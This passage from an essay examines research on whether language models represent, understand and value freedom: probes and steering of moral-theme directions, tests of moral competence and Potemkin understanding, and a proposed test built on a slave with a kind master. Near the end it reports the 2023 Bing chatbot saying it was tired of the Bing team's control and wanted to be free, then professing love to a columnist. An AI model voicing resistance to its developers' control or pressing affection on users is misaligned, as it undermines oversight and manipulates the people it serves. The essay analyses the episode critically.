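The weights also define a direction. Suppose a model had only two activations per sentence and the probe learned the weights 3 and 4. A sentence with activations 2 and 1 would score 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. If we plot each sentence as a point on graph paper, the weights form an arrow pointing three squares across and four up. Moving a point in the arrow's direction raises its score more than moving it the same distance in any other direction. The arithmetic is the same with 2,048 activations.

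A researcher compares two directions by scaling each arrow to length 1, multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the arrow (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled. If a second probe had the direction (0.8, 0.6), the cosine would be 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees.

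Reblitz-Richardson trained each probe on 32 pairs, or 64 sentences. With 2,048 weights, a probe could almost certainly have separated those sentences even if their labels had been random, so only the results on the test sentences count. The liberty probe classified all 16 test sentences correctly at 13 of the smallest model's 16 layers, but a perfect score on so few sentences is statistically compatible with a true accuracy of about 79 per cent.

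### Moral foundations theory

Reblitz-Richardson took the themes from moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues. According to the theory, human moral judgement draws on several innate concerns, or foundations. The original five are care versus harm, fairness versus cheating, loyalty versus betrayal, authority versus subversion, and sanctity versus degradation. A sixth, liberty versus oppression, came later. The theory groups liberty with care and fairness as foundations that protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as foundations that bind people together.

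The theory is disputed. Some psychologists think all moral judgement is based on perceived harm, and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) notes that surveys in different societies do not consistently reproduce the two groups. The liberty theme is also broad. *MoVa* (2025), a study of how well language models classify moral content, describes it as protecting individual freedom "against coercion and domination". This covers both Berlin's concern and Pettit's, so a model could respond to the theme without distinguishing their conceptions of freedom.

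### Six directions in small models

Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each of the six themes and compared their directions. If all six nearly coincided, a pattern Reblitz-Richardson calls collapse, the model would have a general detector for moral content and nothing specific to liberty. If they were at right angles, a pattern called isolation, the model would represent each theme separately and nothing the themes had in common. In integration, which lies between these two patterns, the directions are distinct but share a component.

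The average cosine between two of the moral directions was about 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson built six probes in the same way for non-moral distinctions, including tense, grammaticality and sentiment. The average cosine between those directions was 0.013, or about 89 degrees, close to what random directions would give. The moral directions therefore have something in common that the non-moral ones lack.

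The result depends heavily on the choice of neutral sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson compared the non-moral themes with one common pool of neutral statements, the average cosine between their directions rose to 0.53, well above the moral figure, because every probe was learning to recognise the same pool. Giving each theme its own matched sentences avoids this problem. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the moral directions might still be similar because they share emotional charge. For example, a sentence about a landlord who locks people in is more upsetting than one about a landlord who sweeps the floor.

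Training on text evidently produced the pattern. In an untrained copy of the smallest model, the average cosine was 0.06 and the probes did no better than guessing. After 5,000 training steps, the cosine was 0.34 and the probes were about 97 per cent accurate, though nobody had labelled the training text by moral theme. But when Reblitz-Richardson grouped moral sentences by their activations alone, the groups hardly matched the six themes, scoring about 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A researcher who knows what to look for can read the themes from the model, but they are not the main way the model sorts moral text, which is some reason to doubt that it formed these categories by itself.

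The directions also did not fall into the theory's two groups, but the statistical test of this was too weak to be conclusive. Six themes can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways, so even if the theory's division had fitted best, the p-value would have been 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the smallest model, the theory's division never ranked higher than fourth of the ten.

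In a middle layer of that model, liberty was closest to authority and loyalty, which belong to the other group:

| Theme | Cosine with liberty | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.324 | 71° |
| Loyalty | 0.317 | 72° |
| Sanctity | 0.252 | 75° |
| Fairness | 0.236 | 76° |
| Care | 0.221 | 77° |

Differences of a few degrees are weak evidence by themselves, because retraining the liberty probe on resampled pairs typically changed its direction by about 36 degrees. But authority and loyalty were also closest to liberty in the first and last layers. Shared topics may explain this, since a sentence about a soldier who obeys an order and a sentence about a subject who resents one both concern commands, permission and punishment. If the liberty direction mainly tracks such topics, its closeness to authority doesn't show whether the model favours liberty or authority.

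This reading is more plausible because the probe only had to distinguish sentences about liberty from neutral ones, not free people from unfree people. A sentence praising an emancipation and a sentence condemning a kidnapping could both count as examples of liberty. The direction is therefore better evidence that the model recognises when freedom is at issue than that it has the concept of freedom. Having the concept would also let it judge who is free.

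A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote most of the sentences, working from examples written by hand. Reblitz-Richardson checked the results against 30 vignettes that psychologists had written and tested on people, five for each theme. In the largest model, the machine-written sentences and the vignettes agreed best on liberty, where their directions had a cosine of 0.21, or about 78 degrees. But by the same method, directions for different themes within the machine-written set had an average cosine of about 0.41 at a nearby layer. Five vignettes give only a rough estimate of a direction, which would lower the agreement. Even so, much of what these directions capture seems to depend on who wrote the sentences.

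Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas that set two themes against each other, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. Each dilemma's direction overlapped more with the directions of its own two themes than with those of unrelated themes. At the layer where the overlap was greatest, a dilemma's two themes accounted for about 12 per cent of its direction on average, compared with 4 per cent for unrelated pairs. The two themes usually contributed about equally, and Reblitz-Richardson infers that the model represents the moral tension before it settles on a judgement. That inference goes too far, because the probes only had to separate dilemmas from neutral sentences, and information about who was right would not have helped with that. We would expect an equal balance whether or not the model had reached a verdict.

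The research institute Ai2 developed all three models, which had about 1 to 7 billion parameters. None had received the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The results may not hold for the much larger assistants that claim to value freedom.

### Information that a model does not use

A probe shows that activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. Similarly, a speedometer needle shows a car's speed, but pushing the needle back will not slow the car. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that later steps never use.

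*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations corresponding to the objects, but changing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, changing the activations altered the answer even though probes could recover little about the count. A probe's success is therefore only weak evidence that a model uses a concept, and its failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. Examining the probe more closely does not solve this problem. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that the features most closely aligned with a truthfulness probe's direction need not be the ones that drive the model's answers.

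To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers change its activations and see how its output changes. They can add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running, which is called steering, or remove the part of the activations that lies along it, which is called ablation. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) steered a model that was choosing which of two documents to answer from. Without steering, the model used the second document 51.5 per cent of the time. Steering one way along the direction raised this to 74.7 per cent, and steering the other way lowered it to 32.2 per cent. Steering along a random direction left it between 51.0 and 52.3 per cent. This comparison is needed because a strong enough push in any direction might disturb a model's answers.

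Some directions that researchers can read have little effect on a model's output when steered. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found a representation of how uncertain a model was about the next piece of text. Steering it changed the model's actual uncertainty by only about 1 to 4 per cent of the amount expected if the output had depended on it. Steering a representation of surprise, by contrast, changed the uncertainty substantially.

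*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes three things people mean when they say a network "represents" something. The weakest claim is that a probe can read it from examples like those used in training. A stronger claim is that the same probe stays accurate, without retraining, when researchers change the facts it is supposed to track. The strongest is that changing the representation changes what the model does.

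The example of the slave with a kind master shows what the second claim would require in the case of freedom. A researcher could train a probe on ordinary cases of free and unfree people, then test it on variations of that story. If the probe's reading changed when only the law changed, it would be tracking something like non-domination. If the reading changed only when the master became cruel, it would be tracking interference, or perhaps just unpleasantness. Neither result would show that the model used this information when giving advice about the slave.

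The causal evidence on liberty is thin. Reblitz-Richardson found that removing one theme's direction from the 7-billion-parameter model affected that theme's continuations more than those of other themes, and that adding the direction had a larger effect at higher doses. But these figures are averages over all six themes, and Reblitz-Richardson did not compare them with random directions. The largest effects came from doses that pushed the activations outside their normal range. Reblitz-Richardson describes the checks as preliminary.

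### Steering moral themes in larger models

Yu and colleagues ran a fuller set of steering experiments, but they tested the original five moral foundations, which don't include liberty. They used 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: seven text predictors and the assistants built from them. Their results apply to freedom only by analogy, but they show whether a similar moral theme can affect a model's output.

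For each theme, they found a direction by averaging a model's activations over about 200 short scenarios and subtracting its average over scenarios in which somebody breaks a social convention. A language model wrote most of the scenarios, and people reviewed them. A separate group of 39 participants rated the generated moral scenarios about as wrong as the originals. Turiel studied the same distinction between moral and conventional violations in children. Comparing these two kinds of violation is stricter than comparing moral sentences with neutral ones, because both involve somebody doing something they should not.

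Yu and colleagues then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral theme. They conclude that models distinguish the themes in a way that matches human judgement, but the separation was modest. When a post labelled with authority was compared with a random comparison post, the authority direction in the typical text predictor scored the labelled post higher about 61 per cent of the time, where guessing would succeed half the time. For loyalty the figure was 56 per cent. Each figure comes from the layer where that direction worked best. Reblitz-Richardson's near-perfect accuracy on matched sentences probably overstates how clearly models mark moral themes in ordinary writing.

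Yu and colleagues steered each model by adding or subtracting a theme's direction in its activations at one layer while the model rated statements on a moral foundations questionnaire. They changed the activations by at most 20 per cent of their usual size. For 68 of the 70 combinations of model and theme, the theme's score rose and fell almost linearly with the amount added or subtracted. In the 11 models they checked, steering lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by no more than 2.25 percentage points, so it had not simply broken the models.

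This is much better evidence than a probe alone that a model's answers depend on these directions. But for each combination, Yu and colleagues considered only the layers where the response was close to a straight line, then selected the one with the strongest response. The count of 68 therefore shows that a suitable layer exists, not that most layers behave this way. They also do not describe a comparison with random directions, which could have shown how often such a search would succeed by chance.

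In 76 per cent of comparisons, steering from authority towards care also changed answers on a separate questionnaire about personal values in the direction psychologists would predict. The effect therefore does not depend only on the wording of one questionnaire. It did not extend reliably to politics, as answers to a question about liberal or conservative views changed as predicted in only 4 of the 14 models.

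All five themes were already detectable in the text predictors. Training them as assistants made care more distinct in one Llama model and all five themes less distinct in one Qwen model. This supports Pock and colleagues' claim that models acquire moral concepts before anyone trains them to behave well. It also suggests that the later training does not always flatten those concepts, though the researchers feared it would, and that its effect depends on how a company does it.

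### Whether a concept that changes choices is a value

If a state inside a model only lets an outsider sort texts about freedom, it gives no reason to think the model values freedom. It does not even meet the teleosemantic requirement that the model itself use the information. A state that changes what the model chooses comes closer to showing that the model values freedom, because part of holding a value is that it influences one's choices.

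But a concept of freedom can influence a system's choices without the system valuing freedom. The secret policeman uses his concept of free speech every day to decide which print shop to raid. If researchers could suppress that concept, he would become worse at his job, and writers would be safer. To count as valuing freedom, a system would have to treat the loss of freedom as a reason against a plan.

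*Echoes of Deeds* (2026) comes nearer to testing this than a questionnaire, because it measured moral choices. It steered eight models along a direction for "moral history", roughly a record of earlier good or bad deeds. In seven of them, steering one way made the moral option more likely and steering the other way made it less likely, by up to about 17 percentage points. The same directions worked both ways in five of the eight models on a separate collection of moral stories. These results show that moral choices can depend on an internal state, but also that an experimenter can easily shift those choices in either direction, whereas a person who values honesty tends to stay honest under a fair amount of pressure. Steering shows what a state does when someone changes it, but we would also need to know what it does when nobody interferes and how stable it is from one conversation to the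 next.

Steering a model may also do little more than rewording the question would. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) found separate directions for moral reasoning about rules and about consequences. Steering along them shifted a model's answers about as much as rewriting the question to emphasise rules instead of consequences. If a liberty direction worked the same way, adding it might only remind the model that liberty was at issue. Such a reminder can influence someone who only wants to give the expected answer as well as someone who values freedom.

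*The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction that looks more like an evaluation, since it seems to record whether the model is on the right track. When researchers pushed the activations towards high value, the model persisted with its current approach to a problem. When they pushed towards low value, it went back and tried something else. If planning to lock up a tenant lowered this value and led a model to abandon the plan, that would resemble treating the tenant's loss of freedom as a reason against the plan.

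However, the same researchers could attach high value to almost anything. They trained models to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", by rewarding answers that used it. The word's internal value rose, and using such words in coding problems could lead a model to justify its work less. A model trained on raters who liked hearing about freedom might come to assign the word "freedom" a high internal value in the same way. It would then have a preference that affects its behaviour, but the preference would be for the word rather than for freedom itself. To show that the model values more than the word, researchers would have to find that the internal value falls when someone loses the ability to leave, including in stories that never mention freedom, and stays level when a slave-owner's speech is full of praise for liberty.

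A more direct test could use the example of the housekeeper's passport. Suppose an assistant objects to writing a staff handbook that requires new housekeepers to hand in their passports. Researchers would first find a direction in the assistant's activations that tracks whether a person could leave, and check it on unfamiliar cases, including one where the housekeeper asks her employer to keep the passport safe. They would then remove that direction while the assistant drafts the handbook. If the objection disappeared, but remained when they instead removed random directions or a direction for emotional charge, the assistant would have been using its concept of freedom to protect somebody. It might still have been doing so for approval, like the minister who defended the press because a foreign patron paid him. Researchers could test for that motive by finding a direction for the approval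 the assistant expects and removing that instead.

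## Tests of whether models understand moral concepts

Most research on whether models understand morality relies on their answers to questions, because anyone can question an assistant, while removing a direction from its activations requires access that companies rarely give to outsiders. A sensible answer about a prisoner's rights might show that a model understands why confinement matters, or only that it was trained on many similar answers.

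### Moral performance and moral competence

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for telling these possibilities apart. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher in the group, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that they want evidence of competence before a hospital lets a model decide who receives a donated organ, because they think competence is the best sign that a model will perform reliably at scale.

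A competent system would have some of the abilities that Hills calls moral understanding, but this definition doesn't require it to care about anyone. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if we reserved the term "moral competence" for agents with motivation and concern for others, current models would not qualify.

Haas and colleagues describe three difficulties in testing for moral competence. One is imitation, which they call the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains that a model may copy the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Training text includes moral questions published by psychologists and philosophers, along with commentary on the answers, so a model can do well on them from memory. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend adversarial questions that a model has not seen before and that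 make it hard to guess what the questioner wants to hear. One of their examples concerns an artificial insemination that produces very odd family relationships.

Another difficulty is that which of the many considerations in a moral case matter depends on the context. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose questions with replaceable parts, some morally relevant and some not. A competent model should change its answer when a relevant part changes and keep it when an irrelevant one does. Such tests can confirm competence as well as reveal its absence, because they show what the answers depend on.

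The remaining difficulty is that moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life, so a tester may have no single correct answer to mark against. May and his colleagues think clever questions cannot remove this problem, and suggest a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Such tests would help only partly with freedom, because Berlin and Pettit disagree about what freedom is despite sharing a philosophical tradition. A tester can still check whether a model applies one conception of freedom consistently. May doubts that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

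### Potemkin understanding

When a student defines a haiku correctly, a teacher will usually assume that the student can recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this assumption may fail for language models. They use the term "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of the same name, for cases where a model can define a concept but can't recognise examples of it.

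Mancoridis and colleagues base their argument on how people misunderstand concepts. Someone who thinks that a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will define the form wrongly and write haiku with the same fault. Because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, a few well-chosen questions can rule out all of these misunderstandings. They call the smallest set of questions that does so a keystone.

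"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). For the concept of a haiku, the text might be a definition or a poem that someone claims is a haiku. If *f*\* is the correct interpretation, a set of texts *S* is a keystone when any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on everything in *S* agrees with it everywhere. A model has Potemkin understanding if its *f* matches *f*\* on all of *S* but differs from it somewhere else. An examination designed for people is therefore a valid test of a model only if the model's possible misunderstandings are the same as ours.

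To measure how often models can define a concept but not use it, the researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After each correct definition, the researchers asked the model to say whether an example fitted the concept, to produce an example that met certain constraints, and to edit an example so that it did or did not fit.

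| Task after a correct definition | Wrong, all seven models | Wrong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wrong, Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | about 27% | about 25% | 33% |
| Produce an example | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit an example | 40% | 29% | 52% |

Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rate so that 1 corresponds to guessing, which gives an overall classification figure of 0.55. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB scheme rhymes alternate lines, but then wrote lines that did not rhyme and acknowledged that they did not.

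A model might fail in this way because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, or because it has no consistent idea of it. The researchers tested for inconsistency by having models write an example or a non-example of a concept and then classify it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o was inconsistent about 32 per cent of the time, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was inconsistent less than 2 per cent of the time. In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and graded the answers. Even o3-mini's grades were wrong about a third of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat these disagreements as a lower bound on misunderstanding. That seems too strong, because a model that understands what a second cousin is can still miscount the generations.

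The researchers also did not give the tasks to people. They say, with examples, that someone who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes. But many law students can recite the definition of a trust and then fail to spot one, so a definition is often a poor keystone for people too. The researchers partly answer this objection by simulating stricter keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed were only modestly better at further classifications.

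None of the 32 concepts was a moral one, and the models tested are all old now, but the study still gives good reason not to accept an assistant's definition of freedom as proof that it understands freedom. The formal definition assumes that a concept has a single correct interpretation, so a tester applying it to freedom could use one interpretation for each conception of freedom. A model would then show a Potemkin failure if it defined non-domination correctly but judged that a slave ceases to be dominated when his master is in a good mood.

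### A world of sentient shapes

Applying a political theory is a harder test than applying a rhyme scheme, because the model must work out which features of a case are relevant to the theory. In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały asked seven models from December 2024 to imagine a world of sentient geometric shapes. Shapes with fewer angles can join the Highest Council more easily, and no shape chooses how many angles it has. The models had to say how this world could be just according to Rawls, and then according to Nozick.

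Rawls allows inequalities only if positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities most benefit the worst off. To answer well, a Rawlsian would therefore look at the shapes with many angles. Nozick thinks a distribution is just if people acquired and exchanged what they hold without violating anyone's rights, however unequal the result is. To answer well, a Nozickian would ask whether anyone had wronged the hexagons, and would not treat their absence from the Council as unjust in itself.

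Asghari and Biały graded the answers as they would grade student essays, and judged that five of the seven models applied Rawls's theory correctly and four applied Nozick's. The best was QwQ-32B-preview, an experimental reasoning model. Its answer on Rawls was that triangles might keep their advantage if the Council they dominated made life better for pentagons and hexagons. On Nozick, it wrote that it was stuck, reasonably, because his theory is mainly about holdings and transactions and the question was about access to office.

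Gemma 2 27B showed the reverse of Potemkin understanding, since it recalled Nozick's ideas only partly but applied them correctly. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, failed on Nozick because they attributed Rawls's principles to him. Gemma 2 9B, which is about the same size, got full marks for both recalling and applying Nozick's theory.

The grading was rather loose. Llama 3.1 8B misread the question and proposed helping shapes with few angles, which already had the advantage, but Asghari and Biały still gave it full marks for applying Rawls. They concede that the philosophers' names might prompt a model to produce familiar sentences with "shapes" in place of "people". Testing a second version of the world, in which having many angles was an advantage, would have helped rule this out, because a model that was only filling in a template might still help the hexagons.

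Both theories give liberty an important place, and QwQ generated arguments from each in turn, though it could hardly have held both. Its answers are evidence that it could reason within a theory, but they don't show whether it accepted either one.

### Scoring the reasoning

Predicting what people say about right and wrong is a different skill from moral reasoning. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a system that predicts people's answers to arithmetic questions. The system would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would call it good at arithmetic. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that tests of moral competence had mostly measured whether models matched human judgements.

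*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead scored models' reasoning about moral problems against lists of criteria that good reasoning should meet. According to *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)*, a blog post about the results, models scored 77.5 per cent on average for avoiding harmful recommendations, but only 41.5 per cent for weighing competing considerations and justifying the trade-off. Suppose a man asks whether to hide his elderly mother's car keys because her eyesight is failing. A model can avoid harmful advice by telling him to consult a doctor. To score well on weighing considerations, it would have to say how much her independence counts against the danger to other people on the road.

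Kilov and colleagues divided moral competence into five tasks: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why each matters, reaching an overall judgement, and recognising what further information is needed. They gave 12 published moral scenarios to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to members of the public. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without knowing which came from a model. No model did significantly worse than the public on any task, and four did better at identifying relevant features. The advantage was small, since even GPT-4o's score, the highest, implies that judges would prefer the features it identified to those the public identified only about 58 per cent of the time.

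In a second experiment the researchers wrote 12 new scenarios, removed morally loaded words and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. They also added answers from professional philosophers. This time three of the six models were significantly worse than the public at picking out the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the weakest, with a score implying that judges would prefer its features about 41 per cent of the time. The models and the philosophers did about as well as the public at giving reasons and reaching conclusions, and the philosophers were no better than the public at picking out relevant features.

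Kilov and colleagues conclude that ordinary test scenarios remove the hardest part of the task for a model, which is working out what matters. This is plausible, but the experiments differed in more than the amount of noise. The stories were different, and mostly British judges replaced mostly North American ones. The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite the stories, which may have helped the two OpenAI models. Neither fell significantly below the public, though that may be a coincidence. On the other hand, the comparison put the models at a disadvantage, because each human answer was the best of several and each model's answer was its first.

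Later work is more favourable to models. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) added irrelevant material to cases and gave them to eight models. The additions significantly changed how many morally relevant features the models listed, but had little effect on what those features were. Its conclusion about moral competence is therefore optimistic. But stability is only part of competence, since a model that answered "harm, honesty and fairness" to every case would be perfectly stable and still miss the morally relevant details specific to each one.

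Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* suggests that current systems probably reason about morality better than the median person. It invites doubters to put a moral problem to one of the best models. Many would be impressed, but such a conversation does not test whether a model notices morally relevant details, which Kilov and colleagues found difficult for models.

### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

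A model's verdicts can also change when nothing morally important has changed. Kilov and colleagues report that in 2022 Albrecht and colleagues reversed models' ethical verdicts by rewording questions without changing their moral content. May and his co-authors cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a brief reply in their own words. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, a study of dilemmas about self-driving cars with failed brakes, describes models' moral decisions as brittle and inconsistent.

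Such results are evidence against a model's competence, but a test's format can also hide that competence. RIET Lab tested twelve recent models on applying moral principles and attributes a large share of their low scores to the output format and to how it framed the task.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied changes that psychologists know to affect people's moral judgements. They took 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as killing a kidnapper to save his hostages, and wrote up to three new versions of each: one that spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, one that described the victims' suffering vividly, and one that turned strangers into the decision-maker's family. To prevent wording from distorting the results, they put each version to a model 60 times, using three forms of the question,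 both orders of the options and ten repetitions of each combination.

Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to favour breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The answers of 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas moved in the same direction. Family ties shifted people's answers most, by about 12 points, and the spelled-out benefits shifted them least, by about 8, whereas the benefits had the largest effect on most models. A model whose answers to the original dilemmas matched people's did not necessarily respond to the changes as people did. GPT-4o mini matched people on 65 per cent of the original dilemmas and OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, on only 35 per cent, but OpenHermes's shifts correlated more closely with people's for benefits and suffering. These correlations are rough because they rest on only 20 dilemmas.

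It is unclear whether a competent judge should have changed her verdict. Sauter and Schirmer kept the outcomes fixed, so two of their three changes add emphasis rather than facts. A reader who changes her mind because the scenario includes the hostages' screams may have noticed something she had overlooked, or she may just be easy to sway. Even the family version is disputed, since on an impartial moral theory a stranger's life matters as much as a relative's. The study shows that context changes models' verdicts, but judging whether a particular change is a sign of competence requires a view about which reasons are good ones.

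### The same verdict for different reasons

Two people may agree that it was wrong to lock a woman in her room, one because she was frightened and the other because she could not leave. They will disagree about a guest whose host locks her bedroom door while she sleeps and unlocks it before she wakes. The guest was never frightened, but for several hours she could not have left.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, looked for differences of this kind between people and models. They selected 500 short cases from the existing ETHICS collection, and three people judged each one. For some kinds of case, people and models also chose the grounds for their judgement from a fixed list. The list for everyday wrongs had ten principles, including harm, promise-keeping, respect and freedom.

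Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority human verdict in 88 to 89 per cent of cases, but their grounds matched much less often. Where judges could choose several principles, the study measured overlap by dividing the number two judges shared by the number that either had chosen. If one chose harm and respect and the other chose harm and promise-keeping, the overlap would be 0.33. Where judges could choose only one ground, the study measured how often two judges chose the same one. The table compares people with one another, people with all seven models in the study, and the three leading models with one another.

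| Grounds for the judgement | People with people | People with models | Leading models with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles behind judgements of excuses | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| What is wrong with an excuse | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Why an expectation is fair or unfair | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

People and models differed most clearly in how they judged excuses. In one case, somebody asks a driver whether he is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and he says no, because he stole the car. All the people and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three people labelled it irrelevant to the toll, while every model labelled it morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often, at 38 per cent, and the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 per cent of the time. The models' answers seem to have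 depended more on the theft itself than on whether it had any bearing on the toll.

Machidon and colleagues are right that models and people who reach the same verdicts may not share the same grounds, but the gap looks smaller in the table than their title suggests. The overlap between people and models was 83 to 89 per cent of the overlap among people. The leading models stand out because they closely resemble each other, so they tend to depart from human judgement in the same direction. The comparison also includes only five people, all of broadly Central European background. As the researchers say, the ground a model selects from a list may not be what produced its verdict.

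### A test for freedom

A test based on the story of the kind master's slave can avoid several of these problems. Each version of the test changes one thing in the original story. In one, a new law takes away the master's power, but he behaves as before. In another, he begins to lock the slave in at night, with no change in the law. Other versions change only an irrelevant detail, such as the slave's name or the day of the week.

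The tester should ask the model to rate the man's freedom from 0 to 10 and present each version in a new conversation, because showing two versions together could signal that the difference between them is supposed to matter. The tester should also run each version several times and in several wordings. If changing the slave's name moves the average rating by half a point, then a half-point change after a new law is not evidence that the law affected the rating, but a change from 2 to 8 is.

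| What changes the rating | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|
| Only the master's legal power | The model is applying freedom as non-domination |
| Only the master's interference | The model is applying freedom as non-interference |
| Both | The model counts both as constraints, or is rating how well the slave's life is going |
| Neither | The model has a fixed answer for stories about slaves |
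| The name or the day as much as anything else | The ratings depend on wording and reveal no conception of freedom |

The story must make clear that the master will never interfere, whatever happens. Otherwise Carter and Kramer could also count the new law as a gain in freedom, because it removes a small risk of interference, and the first pattern would no longer distinguish their view from Pettit's.

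If both changes affect the rating, the tester needs another version to find out why. Suppose the slave hears that an old friend has died abroad. He is unhappier, but nobody has gained power over him or stopped him from doing anything. A model that lowers his rating is probably measuring misfortune. A model that doesn't change it may, without being confused, have a conception of freedom that combines Berlin's concern with Pettit's.

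Because a model may have read about the slave many times, the tester should repeat the whole exercise in a very different setting. For example, a violinist's right to stay in the country might depend on a sponsor who can end it with one email, without giving a reason, but has never threatened to. A rule that let the violinist change sponsors whenever she wished would remove the sponsor's power over her, and an order not to play for other orchestras would be interference. Replacing the violin with a cello should not change the model's ratings. If the ratings change with the law in the slave story but only with the sponsor's behaviour in the violinist story, the model has probably learned Pettit's verdict on a famous example without learning to use his conception of freedom.

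The tasks that Mancoridis and colleagues devised are well suited to testing whether a model understands non-domination. A tester can ask the model to define the term, write a story about someone who suffers domination without interference, and later judge that story without being told where it came from. The tester can also ask for the smallest edit that would free the violinist from domination. Making her sponsor kinder or raising her salary would not free her. A model that defines non-domination well but makes either edit has Potemkin understanding of it.

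Kilov and colleagues tested whether a model can find what matters on its own. A tester could do the same here by mentioning the sponsor's power in one clause of a long letter about rehearsals, rent and the weather, then asking the model what stands out. It would be a good sign if the model asked whether the violinist could find another sponsor.

Finally, the tester should compare a model's stated reasons with its pattern of ratings. If the stated reason for rating the slave unfree is that his master could sell him, the freedom rating should rise when a law forbids the sale. If the rating doesn't change, it does not depend on the stated reason.

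A model could pass by following a single conception throughout, or by switching accurately between Berlin's and Pettit's when asked. Switching would be strong evidence that it understands both. But a good teacher of political theory can switch between them for her students without revealing which conception she accepts, or what she would do if the violinist's sponsor asked her to draft the email.

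## Evidence of values in what models say and do

An assistant might see exactly what gives the sponsor power over the violinist and still write a courteous email for him ending her right to stay. Its understanding of non-domination would then make no difference to what it did for him. Researchers have looked for models' values in their statements about themselves, their answers to questionnaires, their conversations with the public and their behaviour after further training. Few of these studies set out to examine freedom, so most of the evidence about it is indirect.

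### A chatbot that said it wanted to be free

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for the *New York Times*, had a long conversation with a chatbot that Microsoft was testing in its search engine, Bing. He asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people hide. The chatbot wrote that it was tired of its rules and the Bing team's control and wanted to be free. Later it declared that it loved him. When Roose asked for help buying a rake, it gave him information about rakes and then started writing about love again.

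The chatbot used the word "free" competently. MacCallum could have identified the chatbot as the agent and the Bing team's rules as the constraint. But people have written about artificial beings that rebel against their makers since at least Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), and a network trained to continue text learns from many such stories. When a user asks a machine to reveal its hidden wishes, a confession is a likely continuation, so the network can produce one whether or not it wishes for anything.

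Training a model as an assistant can change what it says about its values without making those statements more reliable. The model may learn to say that it is content to help or that it values its freedom, depending on which answer raters prefer. A later assistant's calm denial that it wants anything is therefore no better evidence than the Bing chatbot's confession.

A self-report would be better evidence if it varied with the facts it was supposed to report. Suppose Microsoft had relaxed the chatbot's rules in half of its conversations, and the chatbot had complained of confinement only in the other half, without being asked about a hidden self. Its complaints would then have depended on its situation, but that would still not show that it minded the rules.

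### Making models claim to be conscious

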